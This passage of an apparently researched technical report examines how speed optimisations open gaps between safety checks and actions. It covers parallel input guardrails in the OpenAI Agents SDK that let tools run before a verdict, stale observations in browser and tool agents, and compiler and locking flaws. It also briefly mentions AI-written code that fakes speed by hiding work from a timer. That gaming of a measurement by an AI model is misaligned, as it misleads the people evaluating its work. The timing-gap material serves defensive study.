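Frost's company makes the system, and nobody outside it had reproduced the results when the paper appeared. Frost also states that the guarantee covers only the listed patterns. If a model expresses the same harmful idea in other words, an exact filter will release it. Such a filter works best alongside a guardrail that checks meaning.

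### Tools that ran before the guardrail finished

An AI agent can delete a file or cancel an order, as well as produce harmful text, before its guardrail has finished. Developers encountered this problem in the OpenAI Agents SDK, an open-source kit for building agents. They can attach an input guardrail, which examines the user's request and raises an error if the agent should not handle it.

In version 0.0.7, released in early 2025, the guardrail and the agent's first step started together. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (2025), GitHub user rach pointed out that if a guardrail forbids deleting files and the agent controls a file system, the agent may act before the guardrail triggers. rach proposed a change that made the agent wait for the guardrail to finish.

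A maintainer of the kit rejected the change, saying that the existing behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted to wait for the check could run it first in their own code. Asked why, the maintainer answered "for latency". If the guardrail finds no problem, the agent has already made progress by the time the check finishes.

That is a fair reason to start the model early, since its thinking has no outside effects, but not to let the agent use tools early. Unlike Speck, the kit did not hold back outside effects by default, so it relied on the guardrail finishing before the model chose a tool. The guardrail will often finish first when it is a small, fast model and the agent uses a large, slow one, but this is not guaranteed.

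Later in 2025, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, by adeelmc, reported a related problem in version 0.1.0. The guardrail correctly rejected the request and raised its error, but OpenAI's activity records showed that the agent ran tools afterwards. This differs from the earlier complaint, in which the agent could act because the verdict was late.

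The maintainers then added a setting called run_in_parallel. Parallel running stayed the default, but when a developer turns the setting off, the agent does not start until the guardrail has finished. An automated review of the first draft found that this did not yet work for streamed output, where the kit still started the agent's turn before the guardrail had finished. RVV-karma, who wrote the documentation for the setting, gave lower cost and the prevention of race conditions as reasons to turn parallel running off.

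The parallel mode also improved. The early 2026 release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0* list a fix that cancels the model's work when a parallel guardrail rejects the request. This addresses adeelmc's complaint by limiting what the agent can do after the verdict. It doesn't address rach's, because cancelling can't restore a file that the agent has already deleted.

Guardrails still appear to run in parallel with the model by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, states that they do so unless the developer chooses otherwise, and warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail detects a problem. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* for the Python version lists no change to the default up to version 0.13.0.

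OpenAI now explains the choice between blocking and parallel guardrails more openly than the maintainer did in 2025. *Guardrails and human review* advises blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". For cybersecurity agents, it tells developers to check each sensitive tool call before it runs and to block the call if the review times out. The guide also covers human approval and checks attached to individual tools, which can stop an action even when the input guardrail has not finished.

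This is good advice, but developers have to follow it. For a chatbot without tools, the parallel default is mostly harmless as long as the application shows nothing before the guardrail finishes, and the worst result is usually a wasted call to the model. An agent that can cancel orders needs the blocking mode or a check on the tool itself. The sample code in OpenAI's guide turns off parallel running with one line, and a developer who omits that line will see no difference until a guardrail rejects a request too late.

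## AI agents that act on outdated observations

An agent's action can go wrong even if a guardrail approves it before it runs, because the page may have changed since the agent used it to choose the action. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, like those in file systems, but the gap between check and use is far longer because a language model has to reason between observing the page and acting on it.

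### The agent loop

An agent that uses a web browser repeatedly observes the page, reasons about what to do next, and acts, for example by clicking a button. The observation may be a screenshot or a text description of the page's links, buttons and other elements.

A web page can keep changing while the model reasons. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, which is long enough for an advert to load or a price to refresh. In an example from the Forbes homepage, the agent decides to click on a certain spot to continue reading. An advert then loads over part of that spot, so the click lands on the advert and takes the agent to another site. No attacker was involved, and a person would probably have seen the advert appear and moved the mouse.

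Jiang and colleagues define the flaw formally. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and s₂ its state when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable when:

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

The definition requires that the page has changed and that the same action now refers to a different target. The second requirement matters more, because a ticking clock on the page is enough to meet the first. On the Forbes page, the agent clicked a fixed point on the screen. That point was part of the page's own content when the agent looked, but part of the advert when it clicked.

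### How ten browser agents did

To test this systematically, Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DYNWEB. It has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule and five real websites that change by themselves, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. Each case comes with a simple instruction and a rule for judging the result. The team ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases:

| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
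| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket's price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Seven of the ten agents failed every case. The other three failed all the data and validity cases but none of the layout cases.

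The difference came from how the agents click. Those that click at screen coordinates hit whatever is there at the time. The three that resisted layout changes name the element to click, so the click either reaches that element or fails. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every case. Naming the element works like a Unix file descriptor and has the same limit. The agent can reach the right "Buy" button without detecting that the price has gone up. In this report's terms, layout changes break binding, while new prices and expired passwords break freshness.

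Some of the test cases are rather strict. In two, the agent must report a price that updates every few seconds, and it fails if the page shows a newer price by the time it answers. A person reading the price aloud could also fail. The artificial pages are also designed to change while the agent is reasoning, so the results show what happens after such a change, but not how often real pages change during that time.

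In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's actions are outdated when no attacker is involved. They ran an agent on 100 ordinary desktop tasks, three times each, and classed 17.4% of its steps as stale, meaning that a change on the screen had made the action invalid before the agent carried it out. Going by their timings, that is about five steps in a typical 29-step task. Most of these probably did little harm. When the team added a monitor that could cancel outdated actions, it cancelled only about three per hundred tasks, and the agent's success rate hardly changed.

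A broader study of failures, *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), attributes 26.3% of them to observations that were nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. This figure includes errors unrelated to timing, such as an agent trying to tap item 70 on a screen with only 66 items.

### A check just before the click

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence that uses standard browser features to record changes to the page's elements, text and layout while the model reasons. It ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. Immediately before the action, the system checks the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

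The team added this to one of the ten agents, an OpenAI sample application that had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. The agent did not fail in any of these runs. Just warning the model in its instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference, because the model still could not see the page again before clicking.

The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It shortens the window from around ten seconds of reasoning to about 0.13 seconds, the delay between the last look at the record and the action. Browsers cannot combine the check and the action into one atomic operation. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately tried to make changes land in the remaining window, they succeeded in five of 2,000 attempts. That rate is low for a single user, but a malicious page that attracted thousands of agents would still succeed against some of them. Jiang and colleagues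 suggest that browsers could close the window by accepting an action together with a condition, and carrying out the action only if the condition still holds. The lock in Amazon's Route 53 works in much the same way.

A more immediate problem is that the check can cancel too many actions, just as long database transactions can repeatedly fail validation. If relevant changes to a page occur at random, once every ten seconds on average, an agent that reasons for ten seconds and restarts after each cancellation needs an average of almost three attempts per click. A carousel that turns every five seconds could block it indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but their tests measured whether the agent avoided the wrong action and provide little evidence of how often it finished the task.

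Su and colleagues measured how a similar defence, which compares the pixels around the target before each click, affects task success. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, it lowered the success rate of an agent with a large model from 39.5% to 33.3%, and that of one with a smaller model from 34.7% to 32.0%. The results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that a pixel check cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters.

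Their own monitor, NightWatch, uses a small AI model to make that distinction. It continuously checks the screen for a fixed set of conditions, such as whether the target is still there and whether a dialogue box has appeared. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel an action the model has chosen but not yet carried out. In a colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a cyan square, and by then the squares had rotated. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have hit an orange square.

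NightWatch raised the large model's success rate on the web tasks to 44.2% but did not change the smaller model's. When NightWatch could no longer cancel actions, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. NightWatch cannot help when the screen changes faster than the main model can reason, because every new decision is also out of date.

### TOCTOU-Bench: a much shorter window, but most flaws remain

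Agents that use tools such as calendars and bank accounts have a similar gap between one tool call and the next. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting after somebody else has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) created TOCTOU-Bench in *Mind the Gap* to study this. They took 66 tasks from an existing set covering banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and labelled 56 by hand as vulnerable because an early call reads something that a later call assumes hasn't changed.

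They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Detecting risky pairs of tool calls.** A language model read the descriptions of the tools and judged which pairs could form a check followed by a use. A monitor then watched for those pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model answers, but only 14% in the plans that the agent made itself.
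- **Fusing risky pairs** into a single tool, so that the second call follows the first without the model reasoning in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average window from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the window for fused calls was about 95% shorter, but the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%, a drop of roughly three tasks out of 66.

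The main reason is that the system can fuse only the pairs it detects. Suppose that it detects 25% of them, and that every pair starts with the same 1.70-second window. The average window across all the vulnerable pairs is then:

0.25 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 1.70 ≈ 1.29 seconds

That is a reduction of 24%, not 95%, and it falls to about 13% with the 14% detection rate for the agent's own plans. Better detection would therefore help much more than faster fused tools. The detector used only the tool descriptions, whereas the people labelling the tasks also considered the user's request. The request matters because reading a calendar and then sending a message can be harmless in one task and risky in another.

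The 12% is hard to interpret because hand labelling had found vulnerabilities in 55 of the 66 plans (83%). If the monitor did the counting for the executed runs, its low detection rate would explain most of the difference (14% of 83% is about 12%), but Lilienthal and Hong do not say that it did.

Fusing the calls means the model no longer reads the first result before the second call goes out, so ordinary code has to make the decision. This works for a rule such as "pay only if the balance is at least $80", but not if the agent has to read an email and judge whether the sender is trustworthy. Another program can also still change something in the 0.07 seconds that remain between the two calls.

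### Slow reasoning is the main cause

Most of the delay between observation and action in these studies comes from the time the model needs to reason, not from an optimisation. Many optimisations shorten this delay. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to speed up agents that use graphical interfaces, mentions a phone agent that takes 4.3 seconds per step, whereas typical ones take more than 20. The faster agent therefore acts on more recent observations.

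Developers probably leave out the final check because they built their agents for pages that stay still, not because they chose speed over safety. Many standard tests encourage this by using pages that don't change until the agent acts. The browser check takes at most 0.05 seconds in a step of at least five seconds, so skipping it makes an agent no more than about 1% faster.

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) separated the effect of slow reasoning from that of using old information. In one comparison, an agent saw the same changing screens on the same schedule in two conditions. It succeeded 96% of the time when the correct response stayed valid until it acted, and 29% of the time when the task moved on as it would in real life. The agent could evidently work out the correct response, but often only after that response was no longer valid.

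In another test, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, it always missed if it aimed at the position it had first seen. It always hit if the system updated the position just before the click, although the model took exactly as long to reason. Slow reasoning gives conditions time to change, but the harm also depends on the agent acting on an old detail that a much faster process could update. Updating the detail works when the intention stays the same and only the position or value changes. If a rising share price starts to fall, the agent may need to reconsider whether to buy, which takes another round of reasoning.

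### Where optimisation does come in

One common optimisation is to take several actions from a single observation. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for Claude describes batches such as a click followed by typing and a screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use* tells developers to run every action the model returns, in order, before capturing the screen again.

Suppose reasoning takes ten seconds and each action takes one. Three actions take 33 seconds if the agent observes and reasons before each one, but 13 if it reasons once and runs them as a batch. The last action in the batch starts 12 seconds after the observation, compared with ten for a single action, so batching makes the information only slightly older. However, the agent can't see the result of its first action before taking the next. If the first click opens an unexpected dialogue box, the text the agent then types may go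 into the wrong field.

The published evidence is encouraging but limited. *UFO2* (2025), which presents an agent for Windows, reports that batching actions instead of taking them one at a time reduced the number of steps by up to 51.5% on one set of tasks and up to 10% on another, with a similar success rate. But the success rate does not account for wrong clicks that the agent later corrected, or side effects outside the task. The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) sensibly groups actions only when it can predict the states in between, and ends the batch when the next decision needs a new screenshot.

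Agents also reuse old observations. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's working text usually only grows, with each new result added at the end. This suits prefix caching, in which the server reuses its saved calculations for the earlier text. A file that the agent read ten minutes ago therefore stays in the text as it was then, and the agent treats it as current until something prompts it to read the file again. The system can add a fresh reading at the end and still keep the cache, so caching does not make this problem unavoidable. *CoAgent* describes the mechanism but does not measure how many errors it causes.

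The clearest evidence that a speed-up can make observations outdated comes from running several agents at once. Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents at work on a Kubernetes cluster. Some of the programs running on it were using a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair them all, while agent B had to set up a test copy of one of them:

| Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- |
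| Lists the faulty programs | – |
| – | Reads which version the program uses (the faulty one) |
| – | Creates a test copy with that version |
| Repairs the programs on its list | – |

Both agents reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty software and was due to receive real users at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the right version. The common precaution of giving each agent separate things to change would not have helped, because they already changed different things. Each agent relied on information that the other's change made outdated, as happens with write skew in databases.

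On ten tasks chosen because the agents would interfere with each other, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Ordinary database locks made the work safe, but it was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents in turn because each agent held its locks while it reasoned. Lyu and colleagues' system tells an agent when something it has read changes and lets it decide what to redo. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. However, it relies on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials an agent misjudged whether a change mattered.

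Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that checking for changes before an agent's result took effect used about 8% more tokens on one workload, while locking used 1.6 to 2.3 times as many. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. The check would catch the change before the booking goes out, and the agent would only have to redraft the booking.

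### How little researchers have studied this

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveys 39 papers on keeping agents safe when they run commands and use tools, and sorts them into 17 categories. Six papers deal with access control and another six with agents that break out of their restrictions or run risky code. Only two deal with time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problems, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues.

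Rashidi traces several categories to the same mistake, in which a system checks an authorisation once and keeps relying on it without checking again. This covers outdated web pages, permissions that outlast the task they were granted for, and tools that change after the user has approved them, as in the Cursor flaw. The papers on changing tools and those on TOCTOU do not cite each other, although checking again just before use could help with both problems.

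By its own account, the survey's search was not exhaustive, and its count understates how much work exists in the field. Su and colleagues cite two other studies of the delay between observation and action that are not among Rashidi's two. Chen and Wang compare how 18 benchmarks handle timing. Much of this other work treats a late click as a reliability problem and examines whether the agent finished its task, whereas a security researcher would also want to know what the click did instead.

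Research on making agents faster mostly leaves out how old an observation is when the agent acts on it. Bai and colleagues, for example, define measures for response time, the number of observations and the amount of memory an agent uses, but none for the age of its observations. By those measures, an agent that looks at the screen half as often is more efficient, even if it acts on older observations. Developers could calculate this age by timestamping each observation and each action.

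## Why the loss goes unnoticed, and how far the optimisation is to blame

The age of an agent's observations is not the only thing that the usual measurements leave out. Similar gaps help explain how a safety guarantee can disappear without anyone noticing. The argument has three premises:

1. A safety guarantee can depend on the order of events.
2. Engineers accept an optimisation if the outputs stay the same and the speed improves.
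3. Tests and dashboards record outputs and speed, but not order.

If all three premises hold, an optimisation can remove a guarantee while every test passes. The first premise is the best supported, because it requires only that some checks depend on order, and the refund that went out before its verdict shows that at least one does. The other two need more evidence.

### Correct compilers that remove protections

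Compilers are a hard test for the second premise, because researchers have proved mathematically that some compiler optimisations never change a program's results. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) shows that several of these optimisations can still remove a protection the programmer wrote.

Suppose a program reads a password, uses it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that nobody can find it in memory later. Nothing in the program reads the zeros, so the compiler treats the overwriting as wasted work and deletes it. The program gives the same results as before, but the password stays in memory.

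In another of their examples, the source code sets a variable to zero, checks whether the program is running with the right privileges, and loads a secret into the variable only if it is. If the compiler expects the check to pass most of the time, it may load the secret first and replace it with zero if the check fails. The check still runs and the variable still ends up with the right value, but the secret is now in memory before the result of the check is known, even when the check fails.

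The proofs miss this because of what they compare. They show that a program P and its compiled version P′ can produce the same observations:

obs(P) = obs(P′)

Here obs covers the values the programming language defines, such as variables and results. In the usual mathematical model, a function's local variables vanish when the function finishes, but in a real computer their values stay in memory until something overwrites them. If obs also included leftover memory or running time, the equation could fail for the same optimisation.

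Extending a correctness proof to cover security is difficult. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a computer can check fairly quickly whether deleting unused writes has kept a program's results the same. Deciding whether the deletion has created a new leak is much harder, and no method can do it for every program. They offer a cautious method that keeps some unused writes to avoid new leaks, and show that for several other optimisations, correctness does guarantee security.

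The problem also affects carefully written software. Cryptographic programmers try to make code take the same time whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can work out the key by timing it. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found that compilers had undone this in five of the eight libraries it examined, for example by letting a loop stop early. One of the five had a formal proof that its source code was free of such leaks.

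In *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) collected 280 small programs in which a compiler introduced a security bug. Ten mainly involved concurrency or ordering, and eight mainly involved the handling of sensitive data. They selected cases by searching bug reports for likely candidates, so these figures don't show how common each type is. The collection includes both bugs in the compiler itself and optimisations that worked as designed.

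Programmers could avoid these problems by turning off all optimisation, but D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown for the strictest version. Programmers can also mark particular variables so that the compiler does not optimise them, but they often misuse these markings, and some compilers have handled them wrongly. A better long-term fix is to extend the proofs. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) includes such a proof for a function that compares two pieces of memory without revealing their contents through timing.

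Outside compilers, engineers rarely have proof that an optimisation preserves even a program's outputs, so they rely on tests. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written optimisations, checks whether a change applies cleanly, keeps the program working and makes it measurably faster. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which scores AI-written code for graphics chips, adds safeguards against AI systems that make their code look faster by running work where the timer does not count it.

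### Double-checked locking

Programmers can make the same mistake by hand. Many programs create a shared object only when something first needs it. If two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) both find the object missing, they may each create one. A lock, which only one thread can hold at a time, prevents this. But threads then have to take the lock every time they use the object, even after it exists.

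In *Double-Checked Locking*, Schmidt and Harrison (1997) proposed a faster method, which they called an "optimization pattern". A thread first looks for the object without taking the lock, and uses it if it is there. Otherwise the thread takes the lock, looks again, and creates the object if it is still missing.

The first look, made without the lock, can go wrong. To create an object, a thread has to fill in its contents and store its address where other threads can find it. The compiler or the processor may swap these steps, because the order doesn't change the result for the thread doing the work. A second thread can then find the address, skip the lock and use an object that is still empty. If the object were a list of blocked accounts, that thread could let a blocked customer through.

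*The "Double-Checked Locking is Broken" Declaration*, by Bacon, Bloch and colleagues, describes a Java compiler that put the instruction that stored a new object's address before the four that filled in the object. The rules of Java allowed this at the time.

Several repairs failed. One added a second lock around the creation of the object, so that everything inside would finish before the address became visible. But releasing a lock guarantees only that earlier work has finished. Later work can still move ahead of the release, so the compiler could store the address too early. Forcing the first thread to work in order also failed on some processors, because the second thread could still read old contents from its own cache.

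Java 5 made a reliable repair possible by changing the language's rules so that programmers could mark the stored address as something the system must not reorder. Bacon and colleagues also point out that for most applications, taking the lock every time adds little delay. Many programmers had therefore accepted a subtle risk to save very little time.

### What ordinary tests miss

The AWS outage supports the third premise. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says that all the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, passed. He adds that such a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the outage. If the test did fail once, an engineer might press "retry", see it pass and blame the test environment.

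If a bad order occurs once in a million runs, a thousand test runs have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a service that runs the same code ten million times a day will hit it about ten times a day.

Some tests cannot find the problem however often they run. *AccelSync* (An, Wang and Qian, 2026) examines programs for AI chips in which several units work on shared memory at the same time. One unit might calculate the largest number in a list for another to use. Without an instruction to wait, the second unit may read an old value. Developers often test these programs in a simulator that runs the steps one after another, so the right value is always ready.

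Their tool instead checks whether something in the program forces each write to happen before the read that depends on it. It found three missing waits in 6,292 programs from a production library, and flagged 23 of 120 programs written by language models. The practical harm is uncertain, because the team saw inconsistent results from one type of missing wait on a real chip but could not reproduce them after a driver update. Tests of AI coding ability may not reveal this weakness, since existing benchmarks mostly cover code that does one thing at a time, according to *CONCUR* (2026).

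Monitoring has similar limits. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that Amazon's logs made it hard to work out the sequence of events, and that engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one useful alert among many. They knew something was wrong because customers could not connect, but when a late check lets a password leak, the service may keep working normally and set off no alert.

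### Tests that examine order

Some methods test different orders of events, so the third premise is not true of every team. Model checking, which Younas applied to the AWS outage, explores the possible orders in a simplified description of a system. Younas's model was small, and the model checker had stored 23,201 different states when it reported the error.

Model checking tests only a description of the system, and the real code may differ. AWS had no formal model of its DNS system before the outage, and one made at the start would not have caught the race, because later changes introduced it. Howard's team built a model after the outage and used an AI assistant to compare it with the code. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications, but others had led to the race.

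Deterministic simulation runs the real program inside a simulator that controls the timing, the order in which threads run and the delivery of messages. Engineers can force an order they suspect causes a fault and replay it exactly, but they can still miss faults that appear only in orders nobody tries.

A third method analyses records of what a system did, as Jepsen does with databases. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a tool called PObserve, which compares the logs of a running service with its formal specification. This tests the real system under real conditions, but it covers only the orders of events that occurred and the events that were logged. ACIDRain avoided part of this limit by using recorded requests to search for harmful orders that had not happened yet.

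Model checking helped to remove several design errors early when Amazon changed its S3 storage service so that readers would always get the latest version of a file. It can also make a system faster. Engineers who modelled how the Aurora database commits transactions found that they could cut the process from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any safety property. They had good reason to accept this optimisation because they had a test for order.

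There is little evidence on how many companies use such methods. Engineers at AWS have used them since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, and teams working on its main storage, database and computing services use them now. But Brooker and Desai say many experienced developers who join the company are unfamiliar with deterministic simulation, and that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. This is an employer's impression, not a survey, but AWS hires many specialists in this kind of system, so the methods are probably rarer elsewhere.

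### Who reads the documentation

One objection is that vendors document many of their faster modes, including parallel guardrails and delayed database writes, so users who accept the risk have made a choice. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar dispute over compilers. Compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language specification and understand all its assumptions, but programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

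The objection works for an engineer who reads the warning and picks the setting, but less well for people who inherit that setting. Red Hat says in its notice about the Xen double fetch that Linux distributions compile their kernels with optimisations by default. An administrator who installed one of these distributions took on the risk without choosing it, and the customers renting virtual machines were even further removed from the choice. Many owners of the online shops in the ACIDRain study probably inherited their database settings in the same way.

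Documentation can therefore turn a hidden loss into a choice, but whoever sets the default usually makes that choice. The documentation should also name the guarantee users lose, as well as the speed they gain.

### Partial checks

A second objection is that a fast, partial check may do more good than a complete one that people switch off. Protection depends on both how many users keep the check and how much it stops:

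protection = share of users who keep it on × share of harm it stops

Suppose a complete check stops 99% of harmful acts, but only 40% of users put up with the delay. It then prevents about 40% of the harm. A faster check that stops 80% and keeps 90% of its users prevents 72%. With these invented figures, insisting on the complete check would be a mistake.

The result can change when the harm comes from attackers, who can learn to exploit what the partial check misses. If the check then stops only 20% of attacks, overall protection falls to 18%. The objection is therefore strongest for accidents and careless misuse.

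It also assumes that the only choices are a slow check and a weak one. When Linux receives data from a network card, for instance, copying each packet avoids most of the slowdown that strict mode causes, without the gap that deferred mode leaves. Engineers should find out whether they can make the complete check faster before settling for a partial one.

### Which flaws come from optimisation

The third objection is that many of these races would exist if nobody had tried to save time. This is true, and it matters for the repair. A useful test is to imagine removing the speed-up and leaving everything else alone. If the flaw would remain, the optimisation is not its main cause. The main cases divide roughly as follows:

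| Part played by speed | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The stated reason for changing a check or its timing | Linux's deferred mode, asynchronous memory tags, batch signature checks, weak database isolation, late disk syncing in JetStream, parallel guardrails, double-checked locking |
| A speed-up elsewhere weakened the check as a side effect | Spectre and its relatives, the Xen double fetch, deleted erasure of secrets, the ChatGPT data mix-up, agents working at the same time on one cluster |
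| No shown part | The Unix file-name flaw, the Rust copying tool, the AWS outage, Cursor's approval by name, most of the ACIDRain flaws, browser agents that reason slowly |

Cached approvals in API Gateway and Kubernetes presumably belong in the first row too, since such a cache exists mainly to avoid repeated checks. Some cases are hard to place, such as the ChatGPT mix-up, which came only partly from caching.

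The AWS outage is the clearest reason not to blame speed too quickly. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says his team did not really care about the system's throughput. Surfing Complexity lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage, including the lock, the clean-up and the use of several Enactors, and describes all of them as measures to improve reliability. Extra copies of a component, like a speed-up, can open a gap between a check and the use of its result.

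The table includes only documented cases relevant to the subject, so it cannot show what proportion of such flaws optimisation causes. For online shops, ACIDRain suggests that optimisation causes a minority of them, since weak isolation explained only five of the 22 flaws.

The right repair differs between the rows. Where speed was the stated reason, engineers can ask how much time the change saves and whether they could save most of it while still holding back the result. Where the loss was a side effect, the people who made the speed-up often had no reason to think about the check, so somebody else has to test the order after each change. In the last row, removing optimisations would slow the system without fixing the flaw. The fix there is usually to add a transaction, a stable reference or a second check just before the act.

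## Designing agents that are fast and still checked before they act

Holding an act back until its check passes works only if the act can wait, and a late check helps only if somebody can still undo what it rejects. The design of a fast agent therefore starts with its tools, and with whether anyone can undo what each of them does. Tool calls fall roughly into four classes:

| Class | Example | If the call was a mistake |
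| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Look up an order | The agent ignores the answer |
| Reversible change | Edit a file, or book a hotel that allows cancellation | Somebody restores the earlier state, perhaps for a fee |
| Repeatable change | Set an order's status to "returned" | The correct call may overwrite it |
| Irreversible act | Send an email or transfer money | Nobody can take it back |

An idempotent change has the same result whether the agent makes it once or twice, so the agent can safely retry it after a lost connection.

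The software around an agent can hold back a call that can't be undone, leaving time to cancel it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The email can't be recalled once sent, but the agent's software can keep it in a queue until the bookings succeed, and delete it if they fail. The queue needs no support from the mail service.

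### Which calls may run early

Agents can save time by making a call before they know that they need it. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, allows this only if the call meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has no side effect.
- It is repeatable, in the sense that the corrected call overwrites the mistaken one.
- The software holds its effect back, for example as a draft or a queued message, and can drop it if the guess was wrong.

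Any other call has to wait, however likely the guess is to be right. Fareed's heading for the rule uses the word "compensable", but the last condition describes holding an effect back, which is safer than compensating for it later. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, a 2026 paper on agents that share a budget, calls compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

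A call can be idempotent and still fail Fareed's test. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Deleting the right file afterwards does not bring the other one back. A call that passes the test can also cause trouble if another program reads the mistaken value before it is corrected.

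For calls that qualify, Fareed gives a formula for whether a guess is worth making:

expected gain = P × V − (1 − P) × C

The expected gain from a guess is PV − (1 − P)C, where P is the chance that the guess is right, V is the value of the time saved and C is the cost of the computation wasted if it is wrong. Suppose a guess is right 60% of the time and saves five seconds of an analyst's time, worth about 14 cents at $100 an hour. If a wrong guess wastes 2 cents of computation, the expected gain is about 7.5 cents.

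The formula has no term for harm, so the rule has to come first. Suppose the call sends an email, and a wrong one costs $50 to put right. With that $50 added to C, the guess must be right more than 99.7% of the time to break even. In *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two small models trained to predict their own next tool call matched it exactly 61% and 66% of the time.

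### A read also sends something out

Even a read can be unsafe, because a search query tells the search company something about the user. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, give the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent built for speed looks up tenant law and, at the same time, searches for vacant apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates in case it needs them. The answer uses only the search on tenant law, but the companies that received the other searches have recorded queries suggesting that the user faces eviction and needs money, which the user never said.

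The team tested how much such abandoned calls reveal. They wrote 30 tasks on sensitive topics and showed Claude Opus 4.7 what an outside company would see, then asked it to pick the topic from a list:

| Arrangement | Topic identified |
| --- | --- |
| No guessing ahead | 44% |
| Guessing ahead, no protection | 97% |
| Guessing ahead with read-only tools | 97% |
| Guessing ahead, records cleaned afterwards | 97% |
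| Guessing ahead with queries in more general terms | 53% |
| Guessing ahead with a local substitute for the outside service | 42% |

Limiting the agent to reads made no difference, because the reads revealed the topic. The team designed the tasks to contain sensitive topics, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary queries. But the ranking was similar when a language model chose the guesses, with the topic identified in 49% of cases without protection, 4% with general queries and none with the substitute.

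A query to an outside service reaches its release point when the agent sends it. A designer should therefore separate local reads, such as opening a file on the agent's own machine, from reads that reveal information to another company. Protecting the outside reads need not slow the agent much. Guessing ahead reduced the time taken by 5.4% with one tool and by 12.3% with several at once, and most of the protections the team timed came within 1.5 percentage points of the larger saving.

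### Running the next call in a private copy

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic method for guessing ahead. While a slow step is still running, a faster model guesses its result and starts the call that would follow. If that call turns out to be the right one, the agent uses the answer already on its way; otherwise it carries on as usual. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time and cut waiting time by up to 20%.

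There is a limit to what this version can save. After a correct guess, the agent waits for the call it has already started and makes no new guess during that step, so it can hide at most every other call. If guessing itself takes no time and succeeds with probability p, the largest possible saving over a long task is:

p / (1 + p)

When 55% of guesses are correct, the method saves about 35% of the time, and even perfect guesses save only half. It also needs calls that the system can reverse or isolate, and the team warns against using it naively for deleting records or placing orders.

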